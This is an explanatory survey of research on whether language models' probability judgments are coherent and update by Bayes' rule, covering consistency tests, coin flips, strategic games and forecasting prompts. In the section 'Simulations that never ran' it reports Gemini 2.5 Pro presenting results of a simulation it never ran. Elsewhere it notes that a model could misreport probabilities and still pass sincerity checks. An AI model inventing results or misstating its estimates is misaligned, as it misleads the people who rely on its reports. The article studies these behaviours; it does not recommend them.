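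When an item about sources or machines gave every number, all seven models were nearly consistent, with mean gaps of at most 0.055. Verbal descriptions alone caused only modest inconsistency, and six of the seven models had mean gaps of 0.11 or less on the verbal items about faulty machines. The largest gaps were on verbal items about combined claims, with means of 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. These items require a model to turn words into numbers, judge the sources and combine several uncertain facts.

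On one of the battery items, DeepSeek had to estimate what share of batteries would keep most of their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. It answered 67.35%, which was the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. That rate was too high because those batteries came disproportionately from a production line that made better ones. When asked for the component probabilities separately, DeepSeek got all of them right, and they imply the correct answer of 60.5%. GLM made the same kind of mistake about fast charging on the same item.

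Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error of direct answers was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Users can still use the gap to spot unreliable answers without knowing the correct ones.

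The gap doesn't show which answer to trust, though. When the two answers conflicted, the direct answer usually had the larger error for Gemini, while the answer calculated from the parts usually had the larger error for Haiku and DeepSeek. For every model, the calculated answer was closer to the truth on fewer than half of all items. This is a problem for systems that would build answers from many smaller probabilities. One such system is Scientist AI, proposed by the research organisation LawZero. Its developers plan to train it to keep these probabilities consistent.

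Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and DeepSeek wrote over 40 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. But the models differ in many other ways, and Potash ran three of them at a different effort setting from the rest, so comparing different wordings of the same question within one model gives better evidence. In those comparisons, the correlations between reasoning length and coherence were close to zero, ranging from −0.08 to +0.13. Every model did some reasoning, so these results don't show how coherent the models would be without it.

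### Separate conversations and shared ones

Potash's prompts contained the evidence, whereas a forecaster has to rely partly on what it already knows. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal looked for Dutch books in forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B. They wrote 30 scenarios based on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. Ten tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and ten tested whether two wordings of the same event get the same probability. The other ten used a series of six thresholds to test whether a model ever gives a higher probability to an outcome that is harder to reach.

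When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 at some point in 2026, and a 90% probability that it would close below $140. It put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan at 3%, but at 10% when the question said the toll would "reach four figures".

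When the questions came one after another in a single conversation, all three models failed far less often. Gemini failed 10% of the scenarios and Gemma failed one of the 30.

The high violation rates in separate conversations may overstate how inconsistent the models are. Filbry and colleagues counted even tiny differences as violations and allowed some randomness in the models' choice of words. A model whose answers moved between 30% and 35% by chance would often fail the wording test, and with six thresholds, any of 15 pairs could be out of order. A few of the violations may also not be real inconsistencies. Qwen gave a 70% probability that courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots and 60% that they would "strike down" them. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so these answers may be consistent.

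### Does a model have one set of beliefs?

If a model gives an event a probability of 60% in one conversation and gives the opposite event 50% in another, the inconsistency must come from the wording or from chance, because the model is exactly the same program in both. A person who gave those answers on different days might have changed their mind in between.

Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate conversations lack a lasting, shared representation of the model's probabilities, and that the models can follow the rules when their earlier answers are in the conversation. The low failure rates within one conversation support the second point, but they are little evidence of what probabilities the model held beforehand. Once a model has written 60% for an event, it can subtract to get the probability of the opposite, so the two answers will agree even if the 60% was close to arbitrary.

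If the conflicts were due only to chance, the model could still have a single underlying set of probabilities that it reports imprecisely. Filbry and colleagues' test can't rule this out, but it is harder to explain Potash's results that way, because some conflicts remained in GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 after Potash allowed for noise. GPT-6.1 Sol's remaining conflicts were very small, which shows that a model can give nearly consistent answers in separate conversations when the prompt contains the evidence. Filbry and colleagues tested different models, so we don't know whether GPT-6.1 Sol would be equally consistent about Nvidia's share price.

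How well a model's probabilities fit together also depends on how researchers obtain them. Li and colleagues measured Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities in two ways, using the chances it gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word and the numbers it stated. They used 480 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair asking whether a label applied and the other asking whether it did not. The two probabilities in a pair should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by an average of 29 percentage points with the next-word chances and 12 points with the stated numbers. For Jev, which returns probabilities directly, the average was 6 points.

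The two methods also produced opposite errors. With the first, Qwen leaned towards "no" on both questions in 196 pairs and "yes" on both in 4. With the second, it leaned towards "no" on both in 10 pairs and "yes" on both in 47. Qwen therefore seems too reluctant to accept statements under the first method and too willing under the second. Unless the two methods agree, a phrase like "Qwen believes there is a 40% chance" is incomplete without the method used to get the number. The other models' results suggest that Qwen might do better with its reasoning switched on.

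### Stated probabilities and choices

Another test of whether a stated probability reflects a belief is whether it explains what the model does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of patients who might have one of four conditions to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two tasks used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

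Yamin and colleagues checked two things that should hold however a model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms. First, the stated probability should reflect all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease, diagnoses some of them and clears the rest. If the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model's decisions contain information that the 30% left out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

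All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the first check. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted which patients were ill, first using the stated probability alone and then using both the probability and the decision. Adding the decision reduced their squared error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. On the second check, decisions clearly moved with the stated probability in nine combinations, the evidence was inconclusive in six, and Llama 4 Scout's decisions about fever moved the wrong way.

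The missing information doesn't necessarily mean that the models were hiding anything. If a model's stated probability is a noisy report of one underlying estimate, a decision made in another conversation gives a second reading of that estimate, and two readings will predict illness better than one. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing both checks wouldn't prove sincerity either, since a sufficiently capable model could misreport its probabilities and still pass.

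Yamin and colleagues also tested the same models on the law of total probability, by revealing or withholding an extra fact about each patient. The models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities, and those that did well on the decision checks did not necessarily do well on this test. A doctor could therefore use a model's stated probability of heart disease to help predict its recommendation, but could get a different probability by asking about the same patient in steps.

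## Do models keep updating correctly as evidence accumulates?

As evidence accumulates, models usually keep updating in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. When predicting flips of a biased coin, small Llama and Qwen models updated too little and larger ones often too much. In long games, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B reacted less and less to new evidence. Most of these tests used open models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, because the researchers needed token probabilities or access to internal states. The strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

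### Adding up the evidence

In the 1960s, Phillips and Edwards showed people poker chips from one of two bags and, after each chip, asked how probable it was that the chips came from a particular bag. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design for language models.

Suppose the chips in bag A are 40% red, 20% white and 40% blue, while those in bag B are 10% red, 10% white and 80% blue. Someone tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws three chips, replacing each one before drawing the next. A red chip is four times as likely to be drawn from bag A as from bag B, so it adds 2 bits to the log-odds of bag A. A white chip is twice as likely from bag A and adds 1 bit, while a blue chip is half as likely and subtracts 1 bit. The log-odds start at 0, which is a probability of 50%. Drawing one chip of each colour, in any order, brings them to 0 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 bits, or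 odds of 4 to 1 in favour of bag A.

| Order of the chips | Before any chip | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, white, blue | 50% | 80% | 89% | 80% |
| Blue, white, red | 50% | 33% | 50% | 80% |

Adding log-odds in this way is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. The chip draws are independent in this sense because each chip is put back. Three newspapers that copied the same agency report are not, and adding their log-odds would count the report three times. Order can also matter if the situation may have changed. For example, if someone might have swapped the bags halfway through, the latest chips are better evidence about the current bag than the earliest.

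### The martingale property

Bayes' rule also restricts what people can expect of their own future probabilities. Before the first draw, bags A and B are equally probable, so the chance of a red chip is the average of 40% and 10%, or 25%. The chance of a white chip is 15% and that of a blue one is 60%. These chips would change the probability of bag A to 80%, 67% and 33%. The expected value of the new probability is therefore:

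0.25 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.667 + 0.60 × 0.333 = 0.50

Any chip will move the probability, but the expected probability after the next chip equals the present one. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Someone who would answer 90% after a red chip, and 67% and 33% after the others, breaks the rule because the expected value of their answer is 52.5%. They already expect the evidence to favour bag A, so they should have raised their probability before seeing it.

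### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any further training, which researchers call in-context learning. Given a few film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", for instance, it will mark the next one. According to a popular theory, this is implicit Bayesian inference. Training text contains many kinds of document, and a model predicts the next word better if it can work out which kind it is reading. On this theory, the examples in a prompt are evidence about the task, θ, and the model's prediction is an average over the possible tasks:

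P(next answer | examples) = sum over θ of P(next answer | θ) × P(θ | examples)

The last factor is a posterior. The model need not calculate it explicitly, as long as its predictions come out as if it had.

The theory is testable even though nobody knows a model's prior. If the order of the examples carries no information, as with the chips, a Bayesian's predictions can't depend on that order. Conversely, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, anyone whose probabilities for a sequence never depend on its order predicts like a Bayesian with some prior.

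*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) explains the test with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and repeatedly asks a language model to make up results for the other 50, to see how the trial might end. The made-up results add no new information. If 60% of the model's first made-up patients recover, then on average 60% of its last ones should recover too. If the figure has drifted to 70%, the model has changed its prediction by reading its own output. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

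Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on artificial data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' predictions were consistent with Bayesian updating over short sequences but drifted over longer ones in some settings. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as it would under Bayesian updating. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact test but argue that the failures reduce accuracy only slightly. If the correct prediction is 50%, for example, a model might answer 40% when it reads the examples in one order and 60% in another. The average of the two answers is correct, which is the sense of "in expectation" in the title. Relying on a single order gives an error of 0.03 bits, measured by KL divergence.

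Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B random sequences 256 symbols long and compared their predictions of the next symbol with a Bayesian's. With two possible symbols, the average divergence was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger, which correspond to typical errors of about 4 and 3 percentage points in the predicted probabilities. With four possible symbols, the divergences were about twice as large.

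Good predictions after 256 symbols are weak evidence of Bayesian inference, because a model could make them just by repeating the frequencies it has seen. Short sequences are more informative because a model that repeated frequencies after four symbols would give zero probability to any symbol that had not yet appeared, whereas a Bayesian would give it some. Both models gave unseen symbols some probability, and their predictions were much closer to the Bayesian's than to the raw frequencies. But they were less accurate after four symbols than after 256. With four possible symbols, they were 0.12 to 0.13 bits from the Bayesian prediction even after Chlon and colleagues averaged over different orders.

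The sensitivity to order comes largely from how models track each token's position in the text. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position count for each example, the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's predictions across orders fell by a factor of about 21. The same change made the model much worse at a task in which the first example had a special role. Small models they trained without position information gave the same prediction in every order.

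These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues. Chlon and colleagues mostly tested one prediction at a time on real data, where a small error stays small. In a simulated trial, each prediction is based partly on patients the model has already generated, so errors can accumulate. A company could safely use such a model to predict the next patient but still be misled by its simulation of the next 50.

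Drift may also stop after a while. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its own answers are not evidence, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same, but they shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers from separate conversations removed most of the shift. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not guarantee it. Most users also ask a question only once, so they get an answer from before the average settles.

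### Coin flips

Researchers can measure the size of a model's updates with coin flips, because the correct prediction is easy to calculate. If every bias is equally probable beforehand, the probability that the next flip lands heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1) / (n + 2). After 15 heads in 20 flips, it is 16/22, or about 73%.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, by measuring the probability they gave to "heads" as the next word. Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling a base model (one without chat training) how the coin was biased had little effect, and it usually still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Including actual flips in the prompt had more effect. As few as three noticeably improved the predictions, although even 100 did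 not make them exact.

To see how the models used older flips, Gupta and colleagues showed them 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips of one that lands heads 25% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian keeps a count of heads and a count of tails. The models' predictions fitted better with a rule that shrinks both counts before adding each new flip:

heads count = γ × old heads count + 1 if the flip is heads

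tails count = γ × old tails count + 1 if the flip is tails

All flips count equally when γ is 1. If γ is lower, older flips count less, and in the long run the two counts add up to 1/(1−γ). The chat version of Mistral-7B had the highest best-fitting γ of the eight models, 0.91, so even that model predicted as if it had seen only about 11 flips. Llama-3.1-8B predicted as if it had seen about 8, and its chat version about 2. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) applies a similar idea to dice.

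Giving old flips somewhat less weight was reasonable in this experiment because the coin did change, and a Bayesian who allowed for that would do the same. But the coin changed only once in 100 flips, so a model that relies on the last two ignores nearly all its evidence.

Samanta and colleagues tested models on coins with a fixed chance of heads. They showed 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, to three Llama 3 models (3 to 70 billion parameters) and four Qwen 2.5 models (3 to 32 billion). As the flips accumulated, the predictions for coins with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of heads moved apart, more clearly in larger models. Small models often stayed too close to 50%. Larger ones frequently overshot, moving towards 0 or 100% when the correct prediction was far less extreme. Heavily discounting earlier flips could cause such overshooting, since a short run of heads would then outweigh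 everything before it.

Small models also sometimes gave visibly different predictions when the same flips came in a single prompt instead of one at a time. The difference was smaller in larger models, but they still overshot.

Models that inferred a hidden fact more accurately did not reliably make better predictions from it. In another test by Samanta and colleagues, models read up to 50 of a viewer's film ratings, inferred which of four types the viewer belonged to, and predicted the viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predicted ratings did not improve correspondingly.

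### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Most evidence comes in words, and then nobody can say exactly how strong it is. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) got round this by comparing each model's updates with its own likelihoods. In one item, a speaker discussing literature names a favourite author, who might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". For any two options c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x:

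expected update = log [P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The expected update is the log of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the change in the log-odds. Bayes' rule requires the two to be equal. The researchers calculated each probability separately, using the probabilities the model assigned to the relevant words. They did this for 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and preceding conversation in ten categories, using material written by GPT-4o. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the expected and observed updates.

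Imran and colleagues tested base models from five families. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family. The slope is how much the observed update grew for each unit of expected update. It would be 1 if a model updated correctly.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
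| Pythia | 0.21 → 12 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 15 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |

Across all the models, the BCC correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. It also rose with scores on four of six standard tests of ability, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the earlier study's measure, based on the size of errors, penalised models for giving more confident predictions.

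A correlation has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would have a perfect BCC of 1. The slopes show this error, and all were below 0.5. Suppose a model starts with odds of 2 to 1 for Shakespeare over Austen, and its own likelihoods make a taste for social observers four times as probable in someone whose favourite is Austen as in someone whose favourite is Shakespeare. The odds should fall to 1 to 2, a probability of 33% for Shakespeare. With the slope of the larger Llama model, the probability falls only to 51%.

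Part of this under-updating may come from the measurement. A phrase's probability depends on its exact wording as well as its meaning, which makes the expected updates noisy, and such noise flattens a fitted line. Consistent with this, the slopes were lower when the evidence was less probable as text. Imran and colleagues say the cause is unclear. The largest model they tested has about 15 billion parameters, and none of the models had chat training, so it would be risky to extend the trend to current chatbots.

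### Long games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied the BCC to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B as they played three games. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent both choose A or B in each round, and the prompt describes two types of opponent with different habits. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, each A should add 1 bit in favour of the first type, whether it comes in round 1 or round 10.

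Sobotka and colleagues measured the models' beliefs by asking the models directly and by training a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the hidden fact from the numbers inside the language model just before it acts. They call the probe's predictions "internal beliefs".

In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did. The BCC then fell for both, but faster for internal beliefs. The BCC for internal beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the simple game, and by the third turn of the other two games, a version of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. In the simple game, the slope for Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs was about 1 at first, so the updates were the right size, but it later fell below 1. The slope declined similarly for the other models and games.

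The probe's readings may not be the language model's beliefs. The researchers trained the probe to predict the truth, so the probe might do some of the inference itself. To check, they trained an equally simple predictor on the raw history of the game, and that predictor could hardly identify the opponent's type. The language model must therefore have done much of the inference, though it may not have used the result when choosing a move.

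Llama 3.1 70B also represented some of the opponent's moves more clearly than others. In round 15, a probe could recover the first and latest moves most easily and had the most trouble with those in the middle. Under Gupta and colleagues' formula, in which earlier evidence fades steadily, the first move would instead be the hardest to recover. An opponent might exploit the model's weaker representation of the middle rounds by cooperating at the start and the end and cheating in between.

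The same model made too little use of opponents' behaviour in a separate poker test. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 of the model's estimates of an opponent's hand. On average, these were slightly closer to the probabilities implied by the cards alone than to those that also accounted for how the opponent had played.

Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model updates too much or too little. The clearest over-updating came from larger models continuing a lopsided series of coin flips. Under-updating was more common in small models, with verbal evidence, and late in a game. The difference may be because continuing a pattern is close to what language models learn in training, while inferring an opponent's type from the same kind of sequence takes an extra step. Nobody has tested this explanation. The 20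 Questions and ProteinWorld tests in *From Prompts to Posteriors* suggest that reasoning may also matter.

### Combining noisy estimates

When the unknown is a quantity, Bayesian updating means taking an average weighted by precision, which is 1 divided by the square of an estimate's typical error. The precisions of independent estimates add up, as log-odds do. Suppose a model can estimate a distance from a written description with a typical error of 1 metre, and from a picture with a typical error of 3 metres. The precisions are 1 and 1/9, so the description should get 90% of the weight and the picture 10%. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 0.95 metres. Equal weights would raise this to 1.6 metres, which is worse than using the description alone.

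*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models on such problems with reasoning switched off or, for GPT-5 Mini, at its lowest setting. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lengths, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. They received each problem as text, as an image, and as both.

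GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect on the winding path when it had only the text, and much worse when it had only the image. Given both, it should have nearly ignored the image but gave it too much weight. Llama-4 Maverick, a less accurate model overall, had smaller errors when given both than the best weighted average of its separate text and image estimates. It could do this without outperforming Bayes' rule because the weighted average uses only the two final estimates, while a model that sees the text and image together can combine them in more complicated ways.

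Ma and colleagues also checked whether the models relied more on earlier examples when given reason to, such as a blurred image. More accurate models generally shifted in the right direction more often. The score counts only the direction of each shift, so, like the BCC, it would not penalize shifts that are far too small.

### When exact updating makes the answer worse

A model can also apply Bayes' rule correctly and end up further from the truth. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of having a model take in new evidence and measures how far each deviates from a Bayesian update, a quantity it calls the "information processing gap". Some methods were nearly Bayesian. Others seemed to follow rules of thumb that the model had learned, and these often gave better results on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic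 assumptions about the world are wrong, so updating exactly on them leads to wrong answers.

The three newspapers that copied one agency report show how this can happen. A model that assigns each article a probability four times as high if the story is true as if it is false, and treats the articles as independent, should move from 50% to odds of 64 to 1, or 98%. Because there is only one report, the correct odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. A model that always moved half as far in log-odds as its own likelihoods required would reach 8 to 1, or 89%, which is incoherent but closer to the correct answer.

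The kind of under-updating that Imran and colleagues measured might therefore sometimes protect a model from its own overconfident likelihoods. This would fit Potash's finding that calculating an answer from a model's component probabilities usually didn't improve on its direct answer. In the newspaper example, having the model do the calculation in code would still give 98%, because the mistake is treating three copies of one report as three independent reports.

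## Does step-by-step reasoning make the probabilities more coherent?

Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much better at calculating a posterior when the prompt contains the numbers it needs. In tests from October 2026, three open models did badly on such a problem without reasoning and came close to the exact answers with it. Reasoning has less effect when a model must supply the numbers itself, as in forecasting, and there is little evidence that it keeps answers consistent across conversations.

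### Calculating a posterior

The clearest evidence is in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, where Filbry, Melo and Gal tested updating as well as coherence. They ran two tests on Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6-35B with reasoning switched off, then repeated them with reasoning on for the last three, which have a reasoning mode.

One test uses a game of 20 Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, it estimates how likely each animal on its list is to fit all the answers so far. These estimates, scaled to add up to 100%, are its posterior. Filbry and colleagues compared this posterior with the one implied by the model's own likelihoods. To get the likelihoods, they had the model answer questions with each animal in turn as the secret one, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

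Suppose only the hippopotamus and the otter are left, and the answers so far are that the animal swims and that it is dangerous to people. The model gives each answer a probability of 90% when it plays the hippopotamus, and gives them 90% and 10% when it plays the otter. The products are 0.81 and 0.09, so the posterior for the hippopotamus should be 90%. If the model rates the hippopotamus's fit at 80% and the otter's at 40%, its posterior for the hippopotamus is only 67%, which is inconsistent with its own likelihoods.

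The other test, ProteinWorld, has an external right answer. Filbry and colleagues generated worlds of eight proteins with made-up names and random properties, so no model could have read about them. The prompt gives a prior for each protein and the distribution of every property. In each of six rounds, the model chooses one of six experiments, reads the result and states a new probability for each protein.

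In a smaller example, four proteins are equally probable, and an experiment measures a property called the Helix-Torsion Index. The result is −1.47. For each protein the index follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so the likelihood of a result y is:

1/√(2πσ²) × exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²))

The likelihood is 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein (μ = −0.78, σ² = 0.43), 0.012 for Nebulase (μ = 0.94, σ² = 0.81), and almost zero for the other two. Dividing each likelihood by their total gives probabilities of 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 64% and 36%. It ranked the proteins correctly, but its odds correspond to only 0.8 bits of evidence, while the experiment provided 4.9. With reasoning, it wrote out each likelihood and got the exact answer.

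The full tests gave similar results. Without reasoning, all five models were far from the correct posterior after a few rounds of either test. Filbry and colleagues also ran an oracle that updated its probabilities exactly and chose its own questions and experiments. By the end, the oracle gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points higher than any model did. The weaker models almost never identified the animal.

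With reasoning, all three models became much more consistent at 20 Questions, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In ProteinWorld, the models came close to the exact posterior however many experiments they had run, and Gemma 4 31B matched the oracle's success. The models' remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from running out of space before finishing. They also often wasted thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer.

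Reasoning may not explain all of the improvement at 20 Questions. When reasoning was off, Filbry and colleagues used the model's probability of "yes" as the next word. When it was on, they used the numbers the model stated. The two methods can give different results for the same model, as they did for Qwen3.8-27B. ProteinWorld is better evidence because the models had to state a full set of probabilities with reasoning on or off.

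Filbry and colleagues' comparison is also more reliable because they left the models no room to reason in the "off" condition. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 of 20 published comparisons left the model free to reason in writing when it was supposed to answer directly. Even when told to show no working, 29 open models answered at length a third of the time.

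For the most accurate of the 36 models that Ariel and colleagues tested, chain of thought added 2.7 points compared with answers the model gave when asked to be direct, but 16.0 points compared with answers it had to give immediately. A control that only asks the model to be direct can therefore make reasoning look less useful than it is. This problem is hard to avoid with flagship models, because their developers no longer let anyone switch reasoning off.

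### Simulations that never ran

ProteinWorld has a hard version in which the properties depend on one another and the experiments are noisy. No formula gives the likelihoods, but a computer can estimate them by Monte Carlo simulation, generating many random proteins of each kind and averaging the likelihood of the results over them. Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model set up the problem correctly, recognised that no formula would work and chose Monte Carlo simulation. It then reported the output of a simulation it could not run. The table shows its answers for a small example with four equally likely proteins and two experimental results.

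| Protein | Oracle | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

Ignoring the experiments and answering 25% for every protein would have come much closer to the oracle than the invented simulation did, with a KL divergence of 0.06 bits instead of 1.5.

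Telling the model not to simulate stopped the invention, but the model then made another error. It reasoned from the average of each property, ignored the spread around it, and assigned zero probability to two proteins with a combined probability of 42%. This error is especially harmful when more experiments will follow, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

When Filbry and colleagues let the model run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples for each protein. Its answers were within two points of the oracle's in this example, and it did as well as the oracle in the full test. Not every reasoning model invents results when it can't run code. Gemma 4 31B, which also had no code, noticed that it couldn't run a simulation and approximated the answer by hand.

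Models that calculate well could make some specialised software unnecessary. BED-LLM, a program that Choudhury and colleagues designed for 20 Questions, uses a model only to judge how a question would be answered for a given animal, and updates the probabilities itself. Filbry and colleagues compared it with a single prompt telling the model to carry out the whole procedure. The three reasoning models did about as well with the prompt as with BED-LLM, and sometimes better.

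### Bayes' rule on forecasting questions

ProteinWorld supplies the prior and everything needed to work out the likelihoods, whereas a question such as "Will X declare bankruptcy in 2024?" supplies neither. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) included that question among the 100 they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. All the questions had answers by the end of December 2024, months after the models' training data ended.

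Schoenegger and colleagues compared 37 prompts with a control that was just a request for a probability. One of the 37 was an instruction to start with a prior based on historical data or general knowledge, update it for each new piece of information using Bayes' rule, and finish with a posterior. The table shows the results for that prompt and five others. A positive change in the Brier score means less accurate forecasts.

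| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 13.4 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them, choose one | +0.033 | 17.5 points |
| Chain of thought | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many…" | −0.014 | 15.2 points |

Only the two harmful effects were statistically significant in the main analysis. In a simpler analysis that did not account for differences between questions and models, starting with the base rate and thinking of 100 similar cases also had significant benefits. The benefit of chain of thought narrowly missed significance in the simpler analysis, but it may be understated because the control prompt did not forbid the models from reasoning.

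The Bayesian prompt made forecasts more extreme, but that can't be the whole explanation, because chain of thought did so too. A forecast that differs from 50% by d, written as a fraction, has a squared error of:

0.25 + d² − d if it is on the right side of 50%

0.25 + d² + d if it is on the wrong side

Moving away from 50% always adds the d² term, so it lowers the average error only if the forecasts are on the right side of 50% often enough. The published means and standard deviations imply that d² averaged about 0.036 for the control, 0.053 for chain of thought and 0.063 for the Bayesian prompt. The Bayesian prompt's increase of 0.027 over the control accounts for nearly all of its increase in error, so its forecasts were farther from 50% but carried almost no extra information about what would happen. With chain of thought, the error fell despite the larger d², so at least some of the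 extra movement away from 50% was justified.

Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated Bayesian updating superficially. The models also received no news articles with the question, so they had to recall each "new piece of information" the prompt required and guess its strength.

Going through facts one at a time also makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once, as with the three newspapers that copied one report. A model might recall that advertisers have left X and that revenue has fallen, and treat these as independent signs of bankruptcy, even though revenue fell largely because the advertisers left.

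A second study tested 18 longer prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some of the prompts combined the more successful ones from the first study, while others came from published research or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools. No prompt reliably improved the forecasts, and one made them significantly worse, by 0.023. With that prompt, the model had to state its odds, think of two or three related statements, revise the odds as if each were true, and then settle on a final figure. This procedure also depends on conditional probabilities that the model has to make up.

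Results for the reasoning models were similar. The average Brier score was 0.216 for o1 and 0.208 for GPT-4o, whose training data ended in the same month as o1's. The second study left out the original Bayesian prompt, so we don't know whether o1 would have handled it better.

### Can reasoning supply better inputs?

Newer forecasting tests give mixed results on how much reasoning helps. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events for a model that can search for information, GPT-5.5 forecast at five levels of reasoning effort. With no reasoning, its probabilities were extremely poor, although its choice of outcomes was not as bad. Both improved with more effort, but gained little above the "high" setting. Models that reasoned used many of their tokens to work out what probability to give.

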